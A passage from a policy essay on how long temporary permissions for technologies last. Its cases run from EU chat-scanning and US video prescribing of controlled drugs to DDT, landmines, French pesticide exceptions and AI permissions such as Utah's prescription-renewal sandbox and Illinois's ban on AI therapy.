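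The derogation came back in July 2026. Legislators cannot extend a law that has expired, so the Council copied the old regulation, changed the dates, and adopted it on 2 July as a new one running until 3 April 2028. The governments explain in the Council of the EU's *Statement of the Council’s reasons* (2026) that this should leave enough time to adopt the permanent law. Parliament's lead negotiator, Birgit Sippel, had written to them a week earlier to stress that the derogation was temporary and to urge them to work on the permanent law instead.

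The procedure also made it harder for Parliament to refuse again. In March, a majority of those voting could reject the extension. Once the Council has formally adopted a position, Parliament can reject it only with a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720. If Parliament does not decide within about three months, the text becomes law. The 311 members who ended the derogation in March would have needed another 50 votes to stop it in July.

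### Prescribing controlled drugs by video in the United States

Since 2008, American law has generally required a clinician to examine a patient in person before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. Controlled drugs are drugs people may misuse, such as opioids and the stimulants that treat attention deficit disorder. Congress made an exception for public health emergencies. In March 2020 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) began to apply it so patients could get prescriptions by video without risking infection in a waiting room.

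A few weeks before the public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, the DEA proposed to bring back most of the in-person requirement. It received about 38,000 comments, many from worried patients and clinicians, and extended the permission instead.

| Extension | Published | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| First | May 2023 | 11 November 2023, or a year later for patients already being treated by video |
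| Second | October 2023 | 31 December 2024 |
| Third | November 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Fourth | January 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

The need changed between the first row and the last. By 2023 the DEA wanted to prevent people from losing treatment they had already begun and to avoid a rush for in-person appointments, rather than to keep patients out of waiting rooms. A permission creates this kind of need as people come to rely on it, so each extension makes the next one easier to justify. If a video clinic takes on 10,000 patients a year, ending the permission after one year disrupts 10,000 people, and ending it after five years could disrupt 50,000.

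A permanent alternative has been pending since before the pandemic. The 2008 law required the DEA to create a special registration for clinicians who prescribe remotely, and in 2018 Congress gave it a year to do so. The DEA finally proposed one in January 2025. Under the proposal, clinicians who prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs would have to be in the same state as the patient and issue fewer than half of those prescriptions by video. Many clinicians consider these limits unworkable, and they have little reason to accept them while the temporary rule gives them more freedom.

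Some temporary permissions last because there is evidence that they help, not just because of inertia. Christopher Jones and colleagues found in 2022 that Medicare patients with opioid addiction who used telehealth were more likely to stay on their medicine and less likely to need treatment for an overdose. The patients had chosen telehealth, so some of the difference may be due to who they were. Still, if remote treatment works, the old rule was too strict and ending the permission would do harm. In January 2025 the DEA acted on this for one drug, with a final rule that lets clinicians start patients on buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, by phone or video for up to six months.

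The evidence on stimulants is less reassuring. In November 2025 a jury convicted the founder of Done, an online clinic, of conspiring to distribute Adderall to people who had no medical need for it. Under a temporary rule that covers both drugs, the DEA must renew or withdraw the permission for both together.

### What keeps a permission going

In each of these three cases, the people who relied on the permission were easy to find and took part in the decision to renew it. All four organisations that used the French software wanted to keep it, and the senators cited this as a reason to extend the permission. The people burdened by the permissions were scattered, and a commuter filmed for a few seconds has even less reason to organise than a jitney passenger had.

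When a permanent law has been promised, legislators can present renewal as a modest step that avoids disruption for another year or two. Renewal also weakens the pressure to finish the permanent law. The Council could take until November 2025 to agree on a position because scanning was legal in the meantime. But ending the permission does not reliably create that pressure. When Parliament let the derogation lapse, the governments spent the next three months reviving the old text, and the permanent law remained unfinished.

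Changes in the stated need are easier to miss than changes in the end date. The stated reason for the French trial was first the 2024 Games, then the 2030 Games, and then public order in general. Each reason was plausible by itself, so critics had to make a new argument each time. A sunset clause only requires legislators to decide whether the permission should continue. It would be stricter if they also had to show that the original need still existed, and to pass a new law for any other purpose.

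Better trials, with rules set in advance for what to drop, would also help. Before the Games, the French government could have committed to dropping any type of detection if more than half of its alerts were false. That threshold is arbitrary, but a rule like it would probably have ended fire and fall detection in 2025, while intrusion detection might have continued with good reason. Without such a rule, officials can treat almost any result as a reason for further study.

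### Permissions that ended on time

Hand sanitiser is a useful comparison for remote prescribing because both permissions began in the United States in March 2020. Shops had run out of sanitiser, so the FDA let distilleries and other firms make it under relaxed rules. In October 2021, when supplies were plentiful, the FDA announced that the permission would end on 31 December. It gave the firms three more months to distribute what they had already made, and has not brought the policy back.

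Distillers could go back to making whisky, and most had probably lost interest in sanitiser once the price fell. Their customers could buy the same product from an established manufacturer, but a patient whose only psychiatrist is available by video has no such alternative. Anyone could also see from pharmacy shelves that the sanitiser shortage had ended, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether terrorism still threatens large events.

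Temporary permissions are also more likely to end when they hurt organised groups. Drug makers and engineering unions pressed to end the permissions that hurt them, but no company loses money when a railway station analyses its camera images. Privacy groups oppose the practice, and in Brussels they had enough allies to win a vote, but they had to win it again three months later under rules that made winning harder.

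The sunset clauses had some effect. The French trial lapsed for almost a year and the EU derogation for about three months, because supporters failed to get new laws passed in time. The American prescribing rule, which two agencies can extend without a vote in Congress, has never lapsed. Three cases are too few to prove much, but they fit the record of national emergencies, which a president can also renew without Congress. However, a lapse is easy to reverse if the cameras and software stay in place, and France only had to put a new date in the old law to restart its trial.

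## Are restrictions lifted when scarcity or danger returns?

A lapsed permission can return, as the EU's scanning derogation did after three months. Such returns also help test whether governments permit technologies because they need them. If so, governments should loosen a restriction when the shortage or danger returns, about as readily as they imposed it. Governments restricted the insecticide DDT, anti-personnel landmines and a group of pesticides in France, and later allowed some use of each again.

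### DDT from Naples to the Stockholm Convention

The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects. The Allies soon needed it, because typhus and malaria threatened their troops and the war had cut off Japanese supplies of pyrethrum, an insecticide made from flowers. When typhus, which is spread by body lice, broke out in Naples in late 1943, Allied teams blew insecticide powder, increasingly DDT, into the clothes of more than a million people, and the epidemic ended within months. Armies also sprayed DDT to kill malarial mosquitoes in Italy and the Pacific.

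The US government released DDT for civilian sale in August 1945. Health workers sprayed millions of American homes over the next few years. Malaria had been declining since the 1930s, and by the early 1950s it was gone from the country. Both original needs for DDT had ended by then, but American use kept growing until 1959 because farmers had started using it on cotton and other crops.

Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962) made the damage DDT did to birds and fish widely known. In June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, banned nearly all remaining American uses of DDT from the end of that year, overruling a hearing examiner who had recommended against a ban. By then annual use had fallen from about 80 million pounds to 12 million, as insects became resistant and newer insecticides replaced it. The ban exempted exports and public health uses.

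The first test of the DDT ban came soon after it took effect, when tussock moth caterpillars were stripping fir forests in the Northwest. In 1973 the EPA refused to allow DDT against them because it expected a natural virus to end the outbreak. The damage continued, and in 1974 the agency allowed one season of spraying, which covered about 430,000 acres. The virus was already killing the caterpillars by then, so the spraying may have achieved little.

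Sri Lanka resumed spraying DDT when malaria returned, but the insecticide no longer worked as well. The country had cut malaria from millions of cases a year to 17 in 1963, and then stopped spraying. By 1969 it had more than half a million cases. Mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, and in the 1970s the country switched to another insecticide.

The American ban on DDT did not apply in poor countries, and American companies could still export it. Critics often blame the ban for malaria deaths in those countries, but they have a stronger argument about funding. Poor countries' malaria programmes depended on aid donors, many of whom were reluctant to pay for DDT. The World Health Organization (WHO) tried to change this in 2006 by publicly endorsing DDT for spraying inside houses.

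The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, restricts DDT but makes an exception for malaria control. Some environmental groups had wanted to end all DDT use by 2007, but malaria scientists objected. The treaty allows countries to use DDT against disease-carrying insects if they follow WHO guidance and have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. A country that finds it needs DDT again can join the register of users by notifying the treaty's secretariat, without waiting for a vote. The members review at least every three years whether any country still needs it.

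The treaty therefore does little to slow a return to DDT, but limited supply could. China stopped making DDT in the 2000s, which left a state-owned Indian company as almost the only producer.

### South Africa's return to DDT

South Africa stopped using DDT on farms decades ago but continued to spray it inside houses, where mosquitoes rest on the walls. In 1996 its malaria programme switched to pyrethroid insecticides because officials worried about DDT in the environment and in breast milk, and residents disliked the stains it left on their walls. The programme brought DDT back in 2000.

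| Year | Reported malaria cases, rounded |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 8,800 |
| 1996 (switch to pyrethroids) | 27,000 |
| 1997 | 23,100 |
| 1998 | 26,400 |
| 1999 | 51,400 |
| 2000 (return to DDT) | 64,600 |
| 2001 | 26,500 |
| 2002 | 15,600 |
| 2003 | 13,500 |

Cases more than doubled between the two switches, then fell by 59% in a year. But they had already tripled between 1995 and 1996. Most South African cases occur in the first half of the year, and spraying starts later, so the first switch probably had little to do with that increase. Heavy rain after a drought is a more likely cause.

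The mosquitoes themselves are the best evidence that the switch from DDT to pyrethroids mattered later. In 1999 entomologists in KwaZulu-Natal, the province with the most malaria cases, found *Anopheles funestus*, a species DDT had eliminated from South Africa decades earlier, alive in houses sprayed with pyrethroids. Tests showed that these mosquitoes could survive pyrethroids but not DDT.

Even so, DDT doesn't account for the whole fall. The standard malaria drug was failing in most of the patients tested in KwaZulu-Natal, and the province replaced it with a much more effective one in early 2001. At about the same time, a joint programme began spraying houses across the border in southern Mozambique, where many infections originated. Severe floods had also made 2000 an unusually bad year, so some fall was likely anyway.

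The Mozambican teams used a carbamate, a different class of insecticide, and malaria fell there too. So South Africa needed an insecticide that its mosquitoes could not resist. DDT was cheap and long-lasting, but it was probably not the only option.

South Africa returned to DDT about a year after the discovery of resistance. The change was quick partly because DDT had remained legal for malaria control, so the programme only had to change its own policy. The programme set no end date for using DDT, and the country was still spraying it about two decades later.

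### Landmines on the Russian border

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, as do charges that a soldier sets off by remote control. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012. Finland had hesitated because its army relied on mines to defend the country's border with Russia, which is more than 1,300 kilometres long.

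On 18 March 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines and which Russia never joined. They said that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in choosing weapons. Two weeks later, Finland's government said it also intended to leave.

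| Country | Vote in parliament | Notice to the UN | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June 2025 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

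The votes were not close. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 to 18, and Poland's lower house by 413 to 15.

The Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines replied that children set off mines as well as soldiers, and that mines go on killing long after a war. Civilians make up more than 80% of recorded casualties in a typical recent year. Critics also argued that a treaty about conduct in war does little good if countries leave when war becomes likely, and that mines have limited military value. Supporters of withdrawal pointed to Ukraine, where dense Russian minefields helped stop the 2023 counter-offensive. That is good evidence that minefields work, but many of those mines were anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, so it is harder to say how much the banned anti-personnel mines contributed.

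The treaty's rules encouraged an early exit. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a country that is at war at that point stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine, which was in that position, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension. Finland and its neighbours therefore had to leave while the danger was still only predicted.

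Withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty gave Finland, Poland and the Baltic states back the right to use anti-personnel mines, but most of their mines were gone. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million after joining the treaty. In December 2025, Poland said it would make mines for the first time since the Cold War, as part of its border fortifications. Its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said in February 2026 that the country would soon be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose. Finland and Lithuania announced plans in 2025 to start production in 2026, and Latvia also showed interest in making mines. Finland said it would not lay mines in peacetime. Estonia's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it had no plans to develop, stockpile or use mines.

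Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its border is much shorter than Finland's, so it may need mines less, but its government also argued that leaving would weaken the stigma attached to them. About 160 other countries remain members.

### Banned pesticides in France

A French law of 2016 banned neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, from September 2018, with some exemptions until 2020. In 2020 aphids spread virus yellows disease through the sugar beet crop. By December, parliament had passed a law that let beet growers sow seed treated with neonicotinoids until July 2023, subject to approval each year. Growers did so in 2021 and 2022. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not make emergency exceptions for treated seeds that the EU had expressly banned, and France dropped the exemption for 2023.

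The EU still allows acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid, and flupyradifurone, which works in a similar way. In 2025 the French parliament tried to permit exceptions to France's ban on such pesticides, but the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, struck out the provision on 7 August. According to a summary of the ruling by Italy's constitutional court, the exceptions could have applied to any branch of farming, including those under no particular threat, and were not necessarily temporary. The French court held that this left the constitutional right to a healthy environment without legal safeguards.

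Supporters then narrowed the proposal. One bill, on which the Conseil d’État gave its opinion, covered only a few crops, and for cherries, apples and hazelnuts it offered a single three-year exception. The emergency farm law of 2026 divided that period into single years. The joint committee text, in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi d’urgence pour la protection et la souveraineté agricoles* (2026), covers acetamiprid for hazelnuts, and flupyradifurone for apples, cherries and beet seed. At the agriculture minister's request, the health and safety agency Anses can grant an exception for one year, renewable twice, if all of these conditions hold:

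- A serious threat endangers production of the crop.
- Alternatives do not exist or are clearly insufficient.
- A plan for research into alternatives exists.
- On the latest evidence, the use is unlikely to cause significant risks to human health or serious and irreversible harm to the environment.
- For sprayed crops, farmers use the best available techniques to limit drift.

Anses must end the exception if any condition stops being met, and the provisions expire three years after the law is promulgated. Each product also needs an ordinary marketing authorisation or an emergency one under EU law.

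These conditions resemble the essential-use test for ozone-depleting chemicals, but add a sunset clause and a research requirement. The research requirement is weak because it only requires that a plan exist. A speaker in an Assemblée nationale committee complained that the state had cut funding for its programme to develop alternatives.

The National Assembly approved the law by 296 votes to 224, with 41 abstentions (parliamentary television channel LCP, *Urgence agricole*). Government supporters stressed that the ban remained the rule and that Anses would decide on scientific grounds. The Senate completed the law's adoption on 21 July (David, *Le Sénat approuve le projet de loi d’urgence agricole*, 2026). The environment minister resigned over the pesticides (Euronews, *Quels pesticides catastrophiques ont poussé la ministre de l'écologie à démissionner ?*, 2026).

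On 14 August the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the exception. According to LCP's *Acétamipride*, the court accepted that both substances affect pollinators, birds, water and soil and pose risks to human health. But it found that parliament was pursuing the general interest by helping growers face serious dangers to their crops and protecting them from unequal competition within Europe. It attached two reservations, on the area an exception may cover and on the time Anses has to decide. The president promulgated the law on 19 August.

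Unequal competition, unlike a plague of aphids, does not vary with the season. Growers elsewhere in the EU can use acetamiprid every year, so French growers will be at the same disadvantage when the provisions expire in 2029, unless the EU bans it or France permits it permanently. A minister who wants to renew the law could then cite unequal competition even after a run of good harvests.

Industry and campaigners also disagree about whether the danger to beet had returned. Belaud (2026) reported in *Sans néonicotinoïdes, la jaunisse menace les cultures de betteraves sucrières* that the industry's technical institute saw aphid numbers building up in spring 2026. Agir pour l'Environnement, a campaign group on the council that advises Anses on these exceptions, objects that only one year between 2018 and 2026 brought a severe outbreak. In *S'opposer aux insecticides « tueurs d'abeilles »*, the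 group says that yields fell by 27% in 2020, partly for other reasons such as the weather, and proposes insuring farmers against exceptional losses instead.

The group's count understates the risk because it includes three seasons, 2018, 2021 and 2022, when growers sowed treated seed. One of the other six seasons was severe. If that rate continued and every severe year reduced the crop by 27%, the average loss would be 4.5% a year, compared with 3% if all nine seasons counted. Insurance could plausibly cover either loss, although the worst-hit farms would lose far more than the average and sugar factories would still run short of beet.

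Organic beet farmers in northern France told RTL's *On laisse faire la nature* (2026) that they could grow beets without these pesticides, but with more work and lower yields. Anses must decide whether an alternative with those drawbacks is "clearly insufficient", and the law sets no threshold.

In *Loi d'urgence agricole* (2026), the farm unions Jeunes Agriculteurs and FNSEA welcomed the court's ruling, saying it opened up real prospects for farmers. Left-wing deputies introduced a bill to restore the full ban, but a committee rejected it on 21 October (LCP's *La proposition de loi LFI visant à interdire l'acétamipride rejetée en commission*). Générations Futures, which campaigns against pesticides, reports in *Betteraves sucrières* (2026) that on 24 November the advisory council backed an exception for flupyradifurone on beet, despite reservations from the national agricultural research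 institute. Anses told the ministry that it could not decide by that date and expects to do so in mid-January 2027 (Boursorama's *L'Anses rendra mi-janvier sa décision sur la réintroduction d'un insecticide* (2026)).

Similar exceptions are common in France. Grepinet (2026), in *la France est le pays d’Europe qui autorise le plus de pesticides*, reported that the agriculture ministry granted more than 130 exceptions for banned pesticides in 2025, the most in Europe. The ministry was on course to grant far more in 2026.

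### Is the pattern symmetrical?

| Technology | When the need returned | When governments allowed it again | How far | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT in American forests | 1972–73 | 1974 | One pest, in one region | One season |
| DDT in South African houses | By 1999 | 2000 | Spraying inside houses | None |
| Treated beet seed in France | Summer 2020 | December 2020 | One crop | July 2023 |
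| Anti-personnel mines | February 2022 | December 2025 to February 2026 | Every use | None |
| Acetamiprid and flupyradifurone in France | Disputed | August 2026, if Anses agrees | Four crops | August 2029 |

Governments moved to relax restrictions faster than they had adopted them. The United States banned DDT 27 years after its civilian release, but allowed its use in a forest less than two years after the ban. Finland joined the mine treaty 15 years after it opened and announced its departure about three years after the invasion of Ukraine. The comparison depends on the starting date, though. Measured from Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, the border states waited 11 years to announce their departure.

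Most of the permissions that returned were narrower than the original ones. American farmers did not get DDT back for cotton, and French growers of most crops still can't use acetamiprid. Opinion and law had both changed in the meantime, and the French court would not accept an exception that was open-ended or covered all of farming. Withdrawals from the mine treaty are different because a country can't leave a treaty for one stretch of border or for three years. Governments can limit themselves in practice, as Finland says it will, but to return to the treaty they would have to decide to join again.

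Lost capacity slowed the return of landmines more than the treaty did. Withdrawing required six months' notice, while replacing a million mines takes factories, contracts and trained soldiers. California's hydraulic miners had faced a similar problem after 1893, when Congress let them resume but few could afford the dams it required. In Sri Lanka, mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, so allowing its use again could not restore the earlier benefit.

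These cases probably make restrictions look easier to reverse than they are, because in each one the government did reverse course. Norway faced the same neighbour as Finland and kept its ban. The signatories of the 1856 declaration did not bring back privateering in either world war, even when they badly needed to sink enemy shipping, because their navies and submarines could sink it. When West Nile virus reached New York in 1999, the city sprayed other insecticides and did not need DDT. A returning danger gives a government reason to lift a restriction, but a government with an acceptable substitute can keep it.

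## How durable are permissions to use AI in particular sectors?

Governments now let AI do some work that the law otherwise reserves for licensed people, often citing a shortage or a danger. Most of these permissions are at most a few years old, so it is too early to count how many will outlast the need. But their legal terms show how they could end. Some American states have already restricted AI in a field where workers are still scarce.

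### AI prescriptions in Utah

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a regulatory sandbox. The office can suspend a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI answers patients' health questions, to let the AI renew prescriptions a doctor had already written.

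Doctronic based its case on "structural capacity constraints" in Utah's health care, which it described in a proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Prescription renewals take up doctors' time, and patients who wait too long for a renewal may stop taking their medicine. Utah had already let more nurse practitioners, pharmacists and other professionals prescribe, but Doctronic argued that the problems remained.

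A later agreement lets another company, Legion Health, renew some psychiatric medicines. In a briefing on that agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy itself cited a shortage of mental health workers, "leaving up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to behavioral healthcare". Officials have also given reasons unrelated to a shortage, such as expense, which could remain a problem even if Utah had plenty of doctors. When the state announced the Doctronic trial, the senator who had sponsored the sandbox law said that health care had become "too complex and expensive for Utah families", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

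Legally, the permission is a form of enforcement discretion. The state's licensing division promised to "forgo any enforcement action" over the approved renewals for 12 months, and the rules on prescribing did not change. Either the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The agreement allowed one extension of up to 12 months, but the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* now says it may grant two. No extension is automatic, so Doctronic needed a new decision to continue beyond October 2026. After three years at most, a company in the sandbox can continue only if the rule itself changes.

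The trial has three phases. A doctor first approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them, and finally checks only a random sample. A group of medicines can leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions if the office approves. For Legion, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

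These thresholds can detect common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 contained none.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because most benefits were due to be measured in later phases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

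On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board also complained about how late it had learned of the agreement. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. Board members now meet regularly with the AI office to discuss new proposals.

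Utah has since expanded the programme. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported three new trials in October. Two large hospital groups also signed contracts to test tools, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). One trial lets a company called Nolla Health use AI to start patients on acne creams, whereas Doctronic's AI may only renew existing prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients, the AI then prescribes by itself for 500 more while a doctor reviews its decisions daily, and the trial ends on 5 October 2027.

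The shortage of doctors justifies these permissions, but they can continue after it ends. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a company reports on safety and public health benefits by the end of the eleventh month, and can then ask for an extension or a change in the law. Better access to care counts as a benefit, but the company does not have to show that Utah is still short of doctors. The officials' slides for the medical board list four possible long-term models for regulating AI. One would treat AI rather like a new doctor, with federal evaluation of its training, a "digital residency" and continuing discipline by the state. None of the four would withdraw AI once the state had enough clinicians.

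Federal law may be a bigger threat to the trials than the end of the shortage. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's trial raises the question of whether its software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Utah can't waive federal requirements, so its extensions would not protect the companies if the FDA decided to intervene.

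Arizona, Texas and Delaware have also created regulatory sandboxes. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 to let AI developers get waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. By the time a ten-year waiver expired, many patients and clinics would depend on the products.

### Driverless taxis and trucks

Supporters of driverless vehicles cite the danger of human error and a shortage of drivers. The British government notes that human error contributes to 88% of road collisions. In Japan, where the population is ageing and bus companies struggle to find drivers, the government has promoted driverless services since a 2023 change in the law allowed them on public roads.

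The American shortage is more doubtful. In 2021 the American Trucking Associations, which represents employers, estimated that the country needed about 80,000 more truck drivers. But in 2019 the economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco found that the market for truck drivers worked about as well as other labour markets. In their view, firms short of drivers could attract them with better pay. A regulator who accepted the employers' definition might never see the shortage end, because firms would always like more drivers at the existing wage.

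Permissions for driverless cars rarely depend on how many drivers there are. In the United States, a carmaker that wants to sell cars without a steering wheel can apply for a temporary exemption from federal safety standards. The road safety agency can grant one if the cars would be at least as safe overall as cars that meet the standards. An exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year and lasts up to two years, and the carmaker must apply again to continue. Because it covers making and selling cars, those already sold can stay on the road after it ends.

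Even a small equipment rule can affect driverless trucks. When a truck breaks down, the driver must normally put warning triangles on the road, which is impossible if the cab is empty. Waymo and Aurora, two companies that develop driverless vehicles, asked to use flashing beacons instead. The federal trucking agency refused in December 2024, then gave Aurora a waiver in October 2025. The supply of drivers had hardly changed in those ten months, but a new administration had taken office. By law, a waiver lasts at most three months, while an exemption can last five years and requires public notice. Under either, the roads must be at least as safe as under the ordinary rule.

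Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created permits for driverless passenger services. A permit lasts up to five years, and a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local authority that licenses taxis. The government must consider whether a service is likely to help it learn how to serve older and disabled passengers.

A permit can also end early. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in California knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of Cruise's driverless taxis, which dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying the cars were not safe and the company had misrepresented information about them. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits throughout, so the suspension restricted Cruise rather than driverless taxis in general.

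If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, the danger that justifies permitting them won't go away by itself. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles the company's cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Although the researchers worked for Waymo, they published their method, and the difference is large. A government that accepted the figure would have a reason to keep permitting driverless cars for as long as people drive, even if unions persuaded it to require human drivers in some vehicles.

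### Emergencies and military work

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI and requires developers to complete certain checks before selling a system for them. Under Article 46, a national authority can allow a specific system into use while the developer completes the checks, if there are "exceptional reasons" such as public security, the protection of life and health, or the protection of key infrastructure. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the checks, but it requires the developer to finish them without undue delay.

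This derogation excuses the developer only from finishing the procedure first. The authority must already be satisfied that the system meets the Act's requirements. Other member states and the European Commission have 15 days to object. In an urgent case, police or civil protection services can start using a system before they ask for permission, but if the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

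A hospital short of nurses would probably not qualify for an exception from the high-risk rules, because a shortage that may have lasted for years is hard to call exceptional. If its AI tool were a medical device, the exceptions in medical device law would apply instead. Nobody needs an exception until the high-risk rules take effect. They were due to do so in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for most listed uses and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

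The AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion has no end date and applies in peacetime as well as war. A 2023 US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons required senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. By contrast with the AI Act's standing exclusion, the deputy secretary could waive this review, except for the legal review, only "in cases of urgent military need".

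Robots need no special permission to do some dangerous work. No rule reserves bomb disposal for people, for example, and the danger that justifies using robots for it will be as great in twenty years as it is today.

| Permission | Need that supporters cite | Legal form | Longest term | What renewal requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI prescriptions in Utah | Too few clinicians | Enforcement discretion | 12 months, plus two extensions of 12 months | The company's request and the AI office's approval |
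| Cars without normal controls, United States | Crashes | Exemption | Two years | A new application and evidence of equal safety |
| Beacons on driverless trucks, United States | Too few drivers | Waiver | Three months | A new waiver, or an exemption of up to five years |
| Driverless passenger services, Britain | Crashes | Permit | Five years | A new permit decision |
| High-risk AI under Article 46, EU | Exceptional threats | Derogation | Until the checks are finished | No routine renewal, since the checks must be finished |
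| Military AI, EU | National security | Exclusion from the Act | None | Nothing |

Only the EU derogation and the American weapons waiver require an official to find an exceptional or urgent need. The other permissions continue if regulators are satisfied with safety or results. Most of these permissions therefore depend less on need in law than their supporters' arguments suggest, unlike the right to copy semaglutide, which depended on the drug being on a shortage list.

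### Illinois and AI therapy

On 1 August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy, although many parts of the state had too few mental health professionals. Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need a patient's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations, detect emotions or produce treatment plans without their review. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

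The state's licensing department and the Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers backed the ban. By then the public had heard of several alarming cases. In 2023 an American charity for people with eating disorders withdrew a chatbot that had given users dieting advice. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The American Psychological Association warned federal regulators in early 2025 about chatbots that posed as therapists.

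The therapists who backed the ban also stood to gain from it, since it removed a cheap competitor. But this motive is weaker during a shortage, when many therapists have waiting lists and lose little business to chatbots. The association may have been thinking of its members' future earnings, but the evidence of harm was a good reason to act anyway.

Nevada had passed a related law two months earlier. It stops companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, and stops schools from using AI to do the work of counsellors. In October 2025 California barred AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence, and required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In 2026 Tennessee banned presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. These laws mostly restrict what companies can claim, so they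 allow more uses of AI than the Illinois law does.

Utah was also short of mental health workers, but its 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits how companies use personal information. The AI office says the law gave companies "a defined path to offer these tools". Two states with a similar need adopted nearly opposite rules. In Illinois, the licensing department and a professional association supported the restriction, while Utah's medical board could only advise officials who wanted the experiment to continue. The states also have very different politics, so the comparison can't show how much the professions' influence mattered.

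So far, the Illinois law has most clearly affected companies that sell AI specifically for therapy. The makers of one such app, Ash, blocked users in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators. People there could still discuss their problems with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which does not claim to be a therapist, so the ban may have moved some people from a specialised product to a general one. Similarly, when California banned the short-handled hoe, growers gave workers knives instead.

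The ban could also deprive some people of useful treatment. In a Dartmouth College trial of 210 adults, published in March 2025, participants with depression who used a specially designed chatbot called Therabot saw their symptoms fall by about half on average. They improved more than people on a waiting list, but the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a therapist, and researchers monitored its messages. Nobody seems to have measured whether Illinois has had fewer injuries or more untreated illness since the ban.

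Visible harm and professional opposition can clearly lead to a restriction while a shortage continues. It is less certain how often they do, since doctors in Utah also objected and the state still approved more trials.

### When AI itself fills the gap

In many of the older cases, the need faded for reasons unrelated to the technology, as when Novo Nordisk expanded production or Britain's skilled engineers came home from the army. Governments could withdraw the permission because something else now met the need.

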